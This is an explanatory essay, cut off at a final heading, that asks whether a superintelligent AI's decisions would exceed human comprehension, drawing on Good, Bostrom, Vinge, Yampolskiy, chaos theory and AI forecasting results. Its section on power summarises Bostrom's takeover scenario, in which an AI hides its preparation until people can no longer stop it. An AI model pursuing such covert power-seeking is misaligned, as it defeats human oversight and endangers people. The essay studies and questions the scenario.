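# Would a superintelligent AI make decisions beyond human comprehension, and what could humans do about it?

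## What it means for a decision to be beyond human comprehension

A superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds human ability, including that of large groups of experts, on virtually all cognitive tasks. Much of the writing about it concerns how people could control a system more capable than themselves. Part of that problem is whether people could understand why the system's choice of an economic policy, drug design or military strategy was a good one. The answer depends on what "understand" means, and writers on the subject use words like "incomprehensible" for several largely unrelated conditions.

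### Definitions of superintelligence

The classic definition of a superintelligent machine comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* by the mathematician I. J. Good (1965), which describes a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however ...". Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good reasoned that the machine could design better machines, in an "intelligence explosion" that would leave people far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. This condition assumes that people could understand what the machine told them. Good was less confident about the machines that would come later, asking "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

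In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) defined superintelligence as an intellect far cleverer than the ablest people in nearly every field, including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. This definition excludes companies and the scientific community, which can do things no individual can but are not intellects. Nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community, for example. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) defined it as a mind that far outstrips human thinking "in virtually all domains of interest", which excludes a chess program however well it plays.

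*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, has since set a stricter standard by comparing the machine with whole organisations. A superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and it must finish perhaps ten times sooner. The paper limits the experts to 2010 technology because, with unlimited access to later technology, they could in the extreme case build a superintelligence and hand it the problem, and then no machine would ever count as better than they are. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, fall short because each is superhuman in only one domain. The paper also ties superintelligence to a formal measure of intelligence, an agent's average performance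 across all computable tasks, but uses the measure loosely.

All these definitions concern performance. A system could meet any of them and still make decisions that people understand, so the claim that its decisions would be incomprehensible needs a separate argument. To meet the DeepMind bar, a system would have to surpass in about a year what ten thousand experts could do in ten. That is 100,000 person-years of work, or 2,500 forty-year careers, and no single reader could go through a full record of it. But much research goes into dead ends, and the reasons for the final result may fit into a lecture.

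### Five senses of "beyond comprehension"

A decision may be beyond people in any of these ways:

1. Discovery: people could not have found it themselves.
2. Prediction: people could not say in advance that the system would make it.
3. Comprehension: people could not follow the reasons for it, even when told.
4. Verification: people could not establish that it is right.
5. Evaluation: people could not judge whether its result is desirable.

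A person who comprehends a decision can do more than repeat an explanation of it. They grasp why the decision is good well enough to explain it to somebody else, apply the idea in another case and criticise it. Some writers set a much stricter standard. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), for example, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy requires an explanation that is 100% accurate and a person who understands it completely. His example is a neural network that decides on mortgages from a hundred facts about each applicant. An explanation that lists all hundred, with the network's weights, is accurate but useless. One that names only the two most important facts is clear but, strictly speaking, wrong, because the other 98 also contributed and the decision might have been different without them.

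That standard is too strict to be much use here. By the same test, people do not comprehend how they recognise a face, as Yampolskiy points out, or how they do most other things. If two facts largely determine a refusal, an applicant who knows them can explain it, guess what would change it and object if one of them is a postcode. This depends on those two facts being the main ones, because a short explanation can leave out the factor that ought to worry people.

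The five conditions can occur separately. For example, a proof can be infeasible to discover but easy to verify. Bostrom imagines a system of logic with five axioms and one rule of inference, in which someone looks for proofs by trying every combination. For a five-line proof there are 3,125 combinations, which is manageable. For a fifty-line proof there are 5⁵⁰, or about 8.9 × 10³⁴, which is too many for the fastest supercomputer. But a reader who already has the fifty-line proof needs to check only fifty lines.

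People can also verify a result without understanding it. Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof, can certify a proof that no mathematician has read, and AI systems now write such proofs in bulk. Conversely, a patient can understand why a drug that blocks a certain enzyme should lower blood pressure but have no way to verify that it does.

Predicting a decision is largely separate from understanding it. A clerk who has watched a loan program for a year may be able to predict most of its refusals without knowing the reason for any of them, while the answer to a good riddle surprises people and then seems obvious. Vinge's principle is that a less intelligent agent cannot predict every decision of a more intelligent one. This does not by itself imply that the less intelligent agent will fail to understand those decisions afterwards.

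People may be unable to evaluate a decision even when it is predictable and its reasoning and calculations are sound. For example, engineers may produce a clear and correct plan for a dam that anybody could have foreseen, and the people of the valley may still not know whether they want what it would bring. People can also evaluate a result without understanding the decision behind it, as when someone who has recovered from an illness knows that the result is good without knowing what the treatment was.

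### A queen sacrifice and a quiet move

Chess makes it easier to tell which kind of understanding is missing, because the rules fix the goal and everyone can see every move. Suppose a program sacrifices its queen, which forces checkmate in twelve moves. Most players would not have found the move, since giving away the strongest piece looks like a blunder and the checkmate is so far off. Most spectators would not have predicted it either, although once the queen is gone, the opponent may have so few replies that spectators can foresee much of the rest of the game.

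The sacrifice is harder to verify when the opponent has more legal replies. If the sacrifice is the first of the twelve moves, the opponent replies eleven times before the mate. If only one reply is legal each time, the proof is a single line of play, which a club player can check in minutes. If three replies are legal each time, there are up to 3¹¹, or 177,147, lines, and a person checking one a minute without sleeping would need about four months, while a computer would need very little time.

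Yampolskiy uses this sacrifice to illustrate an ideal explanation, in which the program proves that its decision was correct by displaying the forced mate. But such a proof verifies the move without necessarily showing why it works. A player who comprehends the move can point to the weakness it exploits (for example, that the king has no escape square once a rook has left the back rank), look for the same weakness in other games, and tell that the idea would fail if one of the pawns in front of the king stood a square further forward. Someone who has only checked 177,147 lines can do none of this. Evaluating the outcome, however, takes no effort, because checkmate wins the game.

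Now suppose that the chess program, in an even position, moves a pawn at the edge of the board forward one square. The move threatens nothing, and no short line of play justifies it. Its benefit, if it has one, is a slightly better endgame thirty moves later. A person could easily find this move, since it is one of only a few dozen legal ones, and a beginner might play it for lack of a better idea. Someone who has studied the program's games might well predict it too, because the program often makes such pawn moves.

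It is harder to learn why the chess program chose the pawn move. The program can supply a numerical score and some sample continuations, and a grandmaster can add that the move takes a useful square away from an enemy knight. That explanation may be right, or it may fit the move but have had nothing to do with the program's choice. We can find out by testing whether the grandmaster can use the idea to choose good moves in new positions.

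People also cannot prove the pawn move correct in the way that the mating lines prove the sacrifice correct. They can have strong programs play out the position thousands of times, with and without the pawn move, and compare the results. A better score with the move is good evidence for it, but the evidence comes only from games between those programs, and the results would not reveal a weakness they all share.

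After the pawn move, the end of the game is still easy to evaluate, but a person who looks at the board ten moves later may be unable to tell whether things have gone well. Outside chess, there may be no clear final result to wait for. If an AI system advises a government to change how it taxes land, with gains that should arrive in thirty years, people have to decide whether the policy is working and whether they like the society it is producing, without rules that define success. Such advice is much more like the pawn move than the more dramatic sacrifice.

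### Limits of principle and limits of practice

People can't fully work out either chess move because they lack enough time, memory or attention. This is a practical limit, since chess is finite and a player with unlimited time and paper could work through every continuation of both the pawn move and the sacrifice. A limit in principle would remain even with unlimited time, memory and attention. A dog with ten thousand years and a patient teacher would presumably still not learn what a prime number is, and some philosophers think humans are likewise unable to grasp certain concepts, a condition they call cognitive closure.

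Practical limits on human comprehension are easy to document. Good estimated that a person can learn at most ten million statements in a lifetime, which a 1960s machine could store without much difficulty. Yampolskiy compares the seven or so items that people hold in short-term memory with the trillion that a machine might hold. He also believes that people are not smart enough to understand some concepts, but he makes a large concession for a paper that presents impossibility results. When he compares people with more powerful classes of computing machine, he says that people would fail "in practice" but might not fail given infinite time.

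Programs that act too fast for people to follow can do damage without superior intelligence, as in the Flash Crash that Bostrom describes. At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May 2010, a large investor started a program that sold futures contracts at a rate tied to trading volume. High-frequency trading programs passed the contracts back and forth, which raised the volume and made the selling program sell faster. At the lowest point, the market had lost a trillion dollars. An automatic stop halted trading in the contracts at 2:45, and prices steadied when it resumed five seconds later. None of the programs was sophisticated, and people could explain the sequence step by step afterwards, but this didn't help anyone during the crash. The automatic stop did help, and its designers had installed it because they expected events too fast for a human response.

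The kind of limit to expect depends partly on the kind of superintelligence. Bostrom distinguishes three kinds, which the reading guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people cannot manage in practice, much as people can do tasks that other animals cannot. A mind that is only faster might think every thought sooner than people do, yet have only thoughts that a person could have had, so the quality form is the natural place to look for decisions that people could not understand even in principle. The division may not last, though, because Bostrom expects that any of the three could eventually lead to the others.

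People can push back limits of practice by writing things down, using computers, dividing the work or training for longer. Good observed that many chess ideas that require imagination in an amateur are routine for a master, so what looks like a lack of intelligence is sometimes a lack of training. No single engineer understands every part of an airliner, but the engineers together do. Similarly, a thousand specialists may come to understand in ten years a decision that one reader could not understand in a week. That may be far too late, however, and people who must act before the explanation is finished are no better off than if the limit were one of principle.

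Some fundamental limits apply to a superintelligence as well as to people, so they create no gap between the two. Genewein and colleagues list the speed of light, the energy that computation requires, the imprecision of every measurement and the questions that no program can answer, such as whether an arbitrary program will ever stop running. One of these limits even works in people's favour. Where a simulation is not precise enough, a superintelligence has to run an experiment in real time and wait for the result, as people do.

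Some writers hold that people could not follow a superintelligence's reasons, either because humans cannot grasp certain concepts or because they could not overcome their practical limits in time. The physicist David Deutsch holds that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that has an explanation, and so face only practical limits. Others doubt that comprehension matters so much, either because people can verify decisions they do not comprehend or because they think superintelligence is incoherent or unlikely.

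## The case that greater intelligence brings better decisions

It would matter much less that people could not follow a superintelligence's decisions if those decisions were no better than their own. The argument that they would be better, and that this would give the system power over people, has five steps:

1. To make a decision, an agent searches through the options it can think of, predicts where each would lead and takes the one whose predicted outcome best serves its goals.
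2. Greater intelligence improves the search, so the agent considers options that others miss. It also improves the predictions, so the agent ranks the options more accurately.
3. A more intelligent agent with the same goals, information and resources therefore reaches its goals more often.
4. When two agents want incompatible things, the one that reaches its goals more often gains resources at the other's expense, and those resources give it further options.
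5. A system far more intelligent than people, with goals that conflict with theirs, would therefore end up with power over them.

"Better" here means better at serving the agent's own goals. If a superintelligence had harmful goals, its greater intelligence would make it more effective at causing harm.

Step 3 is close to true by definition if intelligence means average performance across many tasks, as it does in the formal measure that Genewein and colleagues use. The best possible agent by that measure is AIXI, a mathematical ideal that no computer can run. It starts with every computable hypothesis about its environment, gives simpler hypotheses more weight, adjusts the weights as observations come in and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward over the long run. No other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all those possible environments. But AIXI does not get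 the highest reward in each of them, and a specialised program may beat it in a narrow domain. So greater intelligence brings better decisions on average, but we still have to find out how much better they would be in a particular field, such as war or monetary policy.

### From better decisions to power

Bostrom calls the extreme case of step 5 a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. In *Superintelligence*, he describes how an AI might get one. Once a system does most of the work of improving itself, its abilities may rise quickly. It could then use them to gain power through means such as planning, persuasion, hacking, technological research and making money. It would prepare in secret until people could no longer stop it, and only then act openly.

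How far ahead the leading AI project gets depends on the gap between projects and the speed of the rise to superintelligence. If the leading projects are a few months apart and the rise takes days, the leader will be far ahead before any other project begins its own rise. If the rise takes decades, rivals will have time to copy, steal or buy what the leader has, and several powers may reach superintelligence together. Even a large lead doesn't guarantee domination. The United States had a nuclear monopoly for four years, until the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, and did not take over the world. Bostrom answers that governments hold back for reasons that might not apply to an AI, such as aversion to risk and the difficulty of getting many people to go along with a plan.

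In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, compares people's position to that of gorillas. Gorillas are much stronger than people, but their survival now depends on what people do with their forests. Russell's "gorilla problem" is the question of whether humans could keep control of their future in a world with more intelligent machines.

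The comparison with gorillas supports step 5 less than it seems to. An unarmed person is no match for a gorilla, and for most of our species' history, people with brains much like ours lived in Africa without endangering gorillas. Humans became powerful by combining intelligence with knowledge accumulated over generations and cooperation in large groups. An AI might have those last two advantages from the start, however, since it can learn from what people have written and its copies can cooperate. More importantly, people choose how to train an AI system and whether to run it, while gorillas had no control over how humans developed.

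### The advantages of digital minds

There are reasons to think that human intelligence is far from the maximum. Several come from *The Problem* (2024), an essay by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if companies build it with anything like current methods. Evolution has had little time to explore possible minds, and it worked under constraints unrelated to thinking, such as the width of the birth canal, which limits the size of a baby's head. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. Within a year, Go programs went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. One of them, AlphaGo Zero, surpassed every human player after training for three days without access to any human games.

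Go is an unusually favourable case for a machine, because a program can play itself millions of times and learn for certain who won each game. A government can't run its economy millions of times to see which tax works best. Still, Genewein and colleagues list six advantages that digital minds have over biological ones in any domain, all of which grow as computers improve. Only some of them would make a single decision better:

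| Advantage | Effect on decisions |
|---|---|
| Faster input and output | The system can read more of the relevant material before a deadline; faster output only lets it act sooner |
| Faster processing | Improves a single decision when time is short |
| Larger working memory | Improves a single decision, since the system can weigh more facts against one another |
| Ability to move between computers | Helps a single decision only if the new computer is more powerful |
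| Exact copying | Mainly multiplies the number of decisions |
| Sharing of experience | Improves the later decisions of every copy |

Copies can improve a single decision when making many attempts is useful. If one copy has a 1% chance of finding a good solution to an engineering problem, and 300 copies try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 95%. But somebody then has to recognise the good solution among 300 candidates, and copies with the same training may all make the same mistake. Genewein and colleagues point out that running more instances of a model does not make the model more intelligent, although a large organisation of them may be far more capable than any one member.

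Sharing experience has drawbacks too, because an agent that only reads about another agent's actions may not learn what caused the results. For example, if doctors give the strongest drug to the sickest patients, hospital records may show that patients on that drug died most often, and an agent reading them could wrongly conclude that the drug was the cause. The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, whom Genewein and colleagues cite, sees an advantage in people's slow communication. Because people can take in and pass on so little, they have to form simple, general models of the world, which a machine that can absorb everything may never need to do. Training on human data seems to give AI systems at least some of these abstractions, but it is unclear whether that is enough.

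Extra speed helps little unless the system also searches well. Suppose a chess program looks ahead ten moves, five by each player, with 35 legal moves at every turn. It would face 35¹⁰, or about 2.8 × 10¹⁵, final positions, and a computer examining 100 million a second would need more than ten months to check them all. A computer ten times faster could not look even one move further ahead in the same time. But a standard shortcut, alpha-beta pruning, lets the program skip lines of play that cannot affect its choice. If it happens to try the best moves first, it has to examine only about 105 million final positions, which takes about a second. Genewein and colleagues conclude that breakthroughs come from more efficient search, for example through better guesses about where to look, and that brute force alone fails in nearly every realistic domain.

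### Chaos and the limits of prediction

Step 2 also requires that better predictions be possible. In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force and the position of every object, and could therefore see the whole future as clearly as the past. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), a post for the research group AI Impacts, argues that no real intelligence could come close to this, because many systems are chaotic. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so a forecaster who knows the starting conditions only approximately cannot predict even approximately what will happen later. After about ten days, for example, weather simulations do worse than a guess from historical averages.

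A short calculation shows how little better measurement helps. Let δ be the error in the initial measurement and λ the rate at which errors grow, which mathematicians call the Lyapunov exponent. After time t, the error is δe^(λt). The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches Δ, the largest error that the forecaster can tolerate. If we set δe^(λt) equal to Δ and solve for t, we get the length of a useful forecast:

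t = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

If errors double every two days, λ is (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35 per day. A superintelligence that measured the initial conditions a million times more accurately than people do would extend the forecast by (1/λ) ln(1,000,000), or about 40 days, because a million is roughly twenty doublings and each takes two days. An improvement by a factor of a billion would add only 60 days.

Even this may be too optimistic for the real atmosphere. Physics Today's *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* recounts a proposal by the meteorologist Edward Lorenz that certain fluids with motion on many scales can be predicted only up to a fixed time, no matter how much the initial error is reduced. This can happen if errors grow faster at smaller scales. For example, if one improvement in measurement adds eight days to the forecast, the next adds four, the next two and so on, the total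 gain never reaches sixteen days. Weather models suggest that the atmosphere has a limit of this kind. Selz and Craig report in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* that tiny disturbances in these models affect even the largest weather patterns after about two weeks.

The human brain may be partly chaotic too. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) puts the timescale of chaos in neurons at less than a second, so even the most accurate possible simulation of someone's brain would soon stop matching the original wherever the brain is chaotic. The page uses this against stories in which an AI's remark slightly changes a person's tone of voice in their next conversation and sets off a chain of events that ends with the AI in control of deadly factories, since no intelligence could predict every link in that chain.

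It is less clear how much chaos in the brain protects people from ordinary manipulation. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) reports that electrical recordings of the whole brain are clearly chaotic during epileptic seizures, but that researchers disagree about normal brain activity. Much human behaviour is also easy to predict, and fraudsters succeed without detailed models of their victims' brains. A fraudster who sends the same message to a million people needs to know only roughly how many will reply, not which ones.

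Forecasters can often predict such totals and averages even when the details are chaotic. For example, past records show roughly how much rain to expect in Paris next July, even though nobody can predict which days it will rain. Heninger and Johnson think a superintelligence could be better than people at this kind of statistical prediction, but they add that the method fails in some chaotic systems because the statistics also change unpredictably.

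### What chaos does to the value of intelligence

AI Impacts uses three games to show how much room there is to improve on human play. Almost everybody can learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so greater intelligence adds nothing. In chess, the best programs have been better than the best people since 1997. In pinball, nobody can plan beyond a few bounces, because each bounce off a disk multiplies the uncertainty in the ball's position by about five. At that rate, an error the width of an atom grows to more than two centimetres after twelve bounces.

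But a limit on predicting the ball is different from a limit on playing the game. *You can't predict a game of pinball* argues from the ball's chaotic bounces that skill has a ceiling, but one reader objected that the argument doesn't show where that ceiling is, even for humans. A good player avoids the most chaotic parts of the table, as AI Impacts acknowledges, and a machine could also react faster than a human.

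The computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that in politics and business, intelligence helps most with short-term goals, where detailed prediction is possible, and long-term success depends more on rules of thumb. Their evidence includes Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists have higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. If they are right, a superintelligence might run a company no better than a human chief executive with AI advisers for the short-term work.

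The Swedish data are weak evidence for this. As AI Impacts points out, chief executives may also need other qualities, such as charisma, and companies that select for several qualities will end up with less of each. Finding good rules of thumb is also difficult, so a more intelligent agent could well find better ones. AI Impacts concludes that chaos makes the advantage of intelligence smaller than one might expect, but not close to zero.

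*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* argues that if chaos prevented effective planning, humans couldn't plan effectively either. Yet humans build cities and eradicate diseases. Those who use chaos as an argument against superintelligence therefore need to claim that people have already found nearly all the regularities there are to find, which is hard to believe while science is still making progress.

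The essay's other objection is that an agent can sometimes control a system that it cannot predict. A double pendulum, which has one pendulum hanging from the end of another, swings chaotically, but rapid vibration can hold it upright. In general, the controller has to correct errors faster than they grow, which makes some systems much easier to control than others. Steering a storm would require adjustments every day, while completely controlling a person's brain would require corrections more than once a second, some of them at precise points inside the brain. A superintelligence might find it easier to change the person's surroundings, as traffic engineers do when they design roads to prevent chaotic flow.

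### Other limits on a superintelligence

Some of the limits that Genewein and colleagues list have little effect on practical decisions. For example, physics caps how fast a given amount of matter can compute, but the cap is roughly 10⁵⁰ bits per second per kilogram, far beyond any existing computer. Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that any consistent formal system capable of arithmetic leaves some statements undecided, and Ganguly (2025) treats this and chaos as two separate limits on algorithmic intelligence. But few decisions depend on an undecidable statement. Similarly, no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will stop, but an engineer usually needs to know this about only one program.

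Time, matter and missing information are more serious obstacles. A superintelligence that designed a perfect vaccine would still need materials, energy and time to build a factory. If nobody had recorded how an epidemic began, the system might be unable to work it out from the remaining evidence. It would also have to run most experiments on economies and societies in real time.

Even severe-looking limits from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, are often easy to get around. A delivery company that wants the shortest route through twenty towns has about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible routes to choose from, and the number grows very rapidly as it adds towns. No known method finds the shortest route quickly in every case. But simple methods usually find a route within a few per cent of the shortest almost at once, and the company would hardly notice the difference. Complexity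 theorists usually prove limits for the worst case, and Genewein and colleagues note that approximate solutions often perform well with far less computation.

Some of these limits are also conjectures. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI systems have produced candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about the minimum time any algorithm needs to solve certain hard problems.

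For these reasons, Genewein and colleagues warn that their list is little help in judging whether a superintelligence could achieve a particular feat, such as curing ageing, simulating a human brain or restoring the pre-industrial climate. To judge that, we would need to know how good an approximation the feat requires and what resources it would take. A cure for ageing, for instance, might not require predicting what every molecule in the body will do.

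### Better decisions than one's rivals

The limits on prediction apply to both sides of a contest, so if a superintelligence cannot foresee a storm, neither can the people who oppose it. To gain an advantage, it only needs to make better decisions than they do, which it can do even with very imperfect foresight. In backgammon, for example, the better player wins more often without being able to predict the dice.

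A small edge can add up over many contests. If contests are independent and one side has a 55% chance of winning each, it will win the majority of 101 contests about 84% of the time, and the majority of 1,001 contests more than 99.9% of the time. An AI that carries out thousands of trades, negotiations or hacking attempts a day could therefore gain a lot from a slight superiority. This means that abilities that only let an AI make more decisions, without improving each one, can also bring power.

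But this reasoning does not show that an AI would gain a decisive strategic advantage. A 55% chance of success is close to a coin toss when everything depends on a single gamble, such as an attempt to seize power. Chaos helps the weaker side, because the more the outcome depends on luck, the closer the odds are to even. The contests may not be independent either, since a thousand copies of the same AI may all fail for the same reason. People can also change the rules after a few losses, for example by refusing to trade with the AI. Bostrom's scenario requires either a very large advantage in the contests that matter most or enough time for a small advantage to accumulate before people respond.

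### AI and human forecasters

Forecasting tournaments test step 2 fairly directly, because they score people and AI systems on the same questions about real events. The system described in *AIA Forecaster* (2025) matched superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, on the ForecastBench benchmark. It did worse than the consensus of heavily traded prediction markets, but combining the two gave better forecasts than the consensus alone. The system's forecasts therefore contained some information that the consensus lacked.

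In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several more systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best of them, from the company Cassi AI, was also the first AI system to rank above the median superforecast on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. These questions often concern one-off events, so they depend less on looking up data than the benchmark's other questions do.

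Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes that this amounts to parity. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but some of its objections are strong. The human forecasts date from 2024, and the institute has to extrapolate from them. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts, although earlier experiments found that teams do better than individuals. And an AI system might score well by copying market prices. Forecasts from GPT-4.5, an older model, correlated at 0.994 with the prices it had seen.

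*The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) strengthens the last objection. By August 2026, ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters, and 442 of them had done worse on market questions than the price they were given. After Dominus corrected for the number of tests, none had demonstrably beaten the price. Cassi's system and the median of human superforecasters came closest. This weakens the claim that AI forecasters have independent insight into such questions, but the human median did not demonstrably beat the price either.

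The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts by running new contests between AI systems and its professional forecasters, whose forecasts it hides from the AI systems. A team of ten professionals competes with a team of the best AI systems, and a score of zero means that the teams did equally well. The AI team scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that it scored −0.26 in the summer, a gap between the teams far too small to distinguish from luck. The best individual people still have an edge, but it is shrinking. Nine of the ten professionals beat every AI system in the spring, and four did in the summer.

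These results have changed some minds. The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he judged that they were close, and noted that AI systems held five of the top ten places in that summer's Metaculus Cup. He works with an AI forecasting company.

AI systems therefore match or nearly match the best human forecasters, but have not clearly surpassed them. They have gone further in mathematics, where de Neufville notes that they can now solve important open problems. We would expect this difference if world events are partly chaotic, leaving less room to improve on human forecasts. But it is too early to tell, because the AI team closed almost the whole gap in about a year, and its scores so far are consistent with it either levelling off or pulling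 ahead.

The tournaments also test only half of step 2. Forecasters answer questions that somebody else has written, mostly about events in the next few months that they cannot influence. A government that wants to reduce homelessness needs accurate forecasts of what each proposed policy would do, but somebody first has to think of a policy that would work. An AI that forecasts no better than people might still be much better at thinking of such policies.

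## The case that humans could not follow those decisions

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that they would understand little of what came afterwards. An editor had earlier rejected his story about a person with artificially increased intelligence, on the grounds that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it. According to Vinge, other writers who tried to work out the future in technical detail felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to place the unknowable millions of years away, but their most careful extrapolations now put it in the near future.

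Vinge argued that novelists cannot work out how a character far more intelligent than themselves would act, and that forecasters have the same difficulty with a real superintelligence. If superintelligences come to make the decisions that shape the world, he concluded, forecasters will not be able to predict what the world will be like.

Novelists can partly get around the difficulty by spending a month on a reply that the character gives in a second, or by inventing a crime and its solution together so that the detective looks brilliant. These tricks work for what Vinge calls weak superhumanity, which corresponds roughly to Bostrom's speed superintelligence, but not for strong superhumanity, which corresponds to quality superintelligence. Forecasters also need less detail than novelists, who have to supply the character's actual words. A forecaster can predict, without naming the drug, that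 a superintelligence will cure a disease.

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson collected comments on Vinge's idea from thirteen people in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Vinge's reply, *Singularity* (1998), made a milder claim, that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". If so, people might still understand some of that progress, and Vinge admitted that he enjoyed speculating about what would follow the singularity.

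### Vinge's principle

Chess illustrates Vinge's principle, that a less intelligent agent cannot predict every decision of a more intelligent one. IBM's program Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's move in every position could have played as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Its programmers could not play nearly that well, so they could not have predicted all of its moves in their heads.

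Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, extends this to superintelligence with a proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. That person could then make the same decisions.
3. The person would therefore be as intelligent as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so nobody can predict its decisions accurately.

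The proof rules out predicting every decision, but not predicting 999 in every thousand. Yampolskiy accepts that people could still predict a superintelligence's behaviour better than chance. However, the decision they missed might be the important one. An amateur can often predict that a grandmaster will recapture a queen, but not the move that wins the game, because the grandmaster's extra skill lies mainly in finding moves that amateurs would not have thought of.

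Step 3 also assumes that anyone who performs as well as a superintelligence is equally intelligent. Someone with a copy of Deep Blue could run it to predict the original's moves perfectly without being any good at chess. The principle therefore applies only to people who predict without such help. It also fails in domains as simple as tic-tac-toe, where people can play perfectly.

People often fail to predict agents no more intelligent than themselves. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a proof by Foster and Young that, in some strategic situations, even perfectly rational agents cannot learn to predict each other's behavior by observing it. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the safest strategy is to choose at random. Two expert players therefore cannot predict each other, though neither finds the other's choices hard to understand.

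Yampolskiy suggests measuring unpredictability by how much an observer's beliefs change on learning the decision. If the observer gave a chess move probability p, the surprise is log₂(1/p) bits. A move that seemed 50% likely gives one bit, and one of twenty equally likely moves gives about 4.3. As a rule of thumb, he expects surprise to increase in proportion to the gap in intelligence between the observer and the decision-maker. But a program that picks its moves at random would surprise observers more, on average, than Deep Blue does, so high surprise is not a sign of deep reasoning.

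Yampolskiy notes that failing to predict a decision is also different from failing to understand it afterwards, and he argues separately for the second.

### Predicting outcomes instead of actions

Deep Blue's programmers did not know its next move, but they knew it would try to win and had good reason to think it would succeed. Being unsure of a smarter agent's next action but more confident of the outcome it will reach is called Vingean uncertainty. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of a passenger in an unfamiliar city whose friend is driving them to the airport. The passenger cannot predict the turns but can predict that they will arrive.

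Suppose a spectator assigns a probability to each of Deep Blue's possible next moves, and a second program picks its moves at random with those probabilities. The spectator's forecasts of the next move are the same for both programs, but the spectator should expect Deep Blue to beat a strong player and the second program to lose. If Deep Blue makes a move that seemed unlikely, it has probably found something good that the spectator missed, whereas the same move by the second program is just chance. The spectator knows that Deep Blue chooses its moves in order to win, which is useful information that the move probabilities leave out.

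Bostrom and the physicist Michael Nielsen, both of whom Yampolskiy quotes at length, used similar reasoning against Vinge's wall. Bostrom thought people could make several predictions about a world with superintelligence. The superintelligence would probably spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several superintelligences competed, people could use economics to predict some of their behaviour. Since people would create the first one, they could influence its values. A superintelligence would be powerful enough to make the world fit its values, so anyone who knew those values could roughly predict what the world would become.

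Nielsen replied that a future is predictable to some extent as long as some outcomes are more likely than others, and that the laws of physics exclude many outcomes. Relativity, for example, gives us good reason to think that even a superintelligence could not send a signal faster than light.

Nielsen is right, but such limits leave open nearly everything that people would want to know. A government cannot use the speed of light to predict which tax a superintelligence will recommend. Bostrom's prediction from values is much more informative, but it works only if people know the system's values. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an essay on predicting AI systems, argue that they would not. If a system's "goal" is just a summary of how it tends to behave, people have to predict its behaviour before they can know the goal. If the system acquires its goal in training, its developers cannot be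 sure which goal it has acquired. For example, they might train a robot to find a red square in a maze, then discover that it has learned to seek any red ground when it gets some paint and starts painting the floor red. Developers could avoid the problem by writing the goal into the system directly, but they do not know how to do this for the kinds of system that look most promising.

Vingean uncertainty means being able to predict the outcome a smarter system will reach without being able to predict its actions. Relying on it requires some evidence about the system's goals. Deep Blue's programmers could be confident about its goal because they had written it into the program themselves, and a passenger trusts the driver because the driver is a friend. Greater intelligence makes a system more likely to achieve its goals, but without such evidence people may not know what those goals are.

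Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum go further and argue that nobody could ever have a simple method for predicting whether a highly intelligent system will behave safely. They say that an intelligent agent cannot be certain of the result of its deliberation before it deliberates. If a simple method could predict that result, the agent could use the method to learn the result without deliberating, which would contradict their premise.

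The weak point of this argument is its demand for certainty. To predict whether a system is safe, people need to know only that its decision will fall within an acceptable range, which is often much easier than predicting the exact decision. For example, someone who hasn't decided between pasta and ratatouille can be almost certain of not choosing poison. Near-certainty may not be enough for a system that could do enormous harm, but the argument does not show that people could never reach it.

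### Options that people would not recognise

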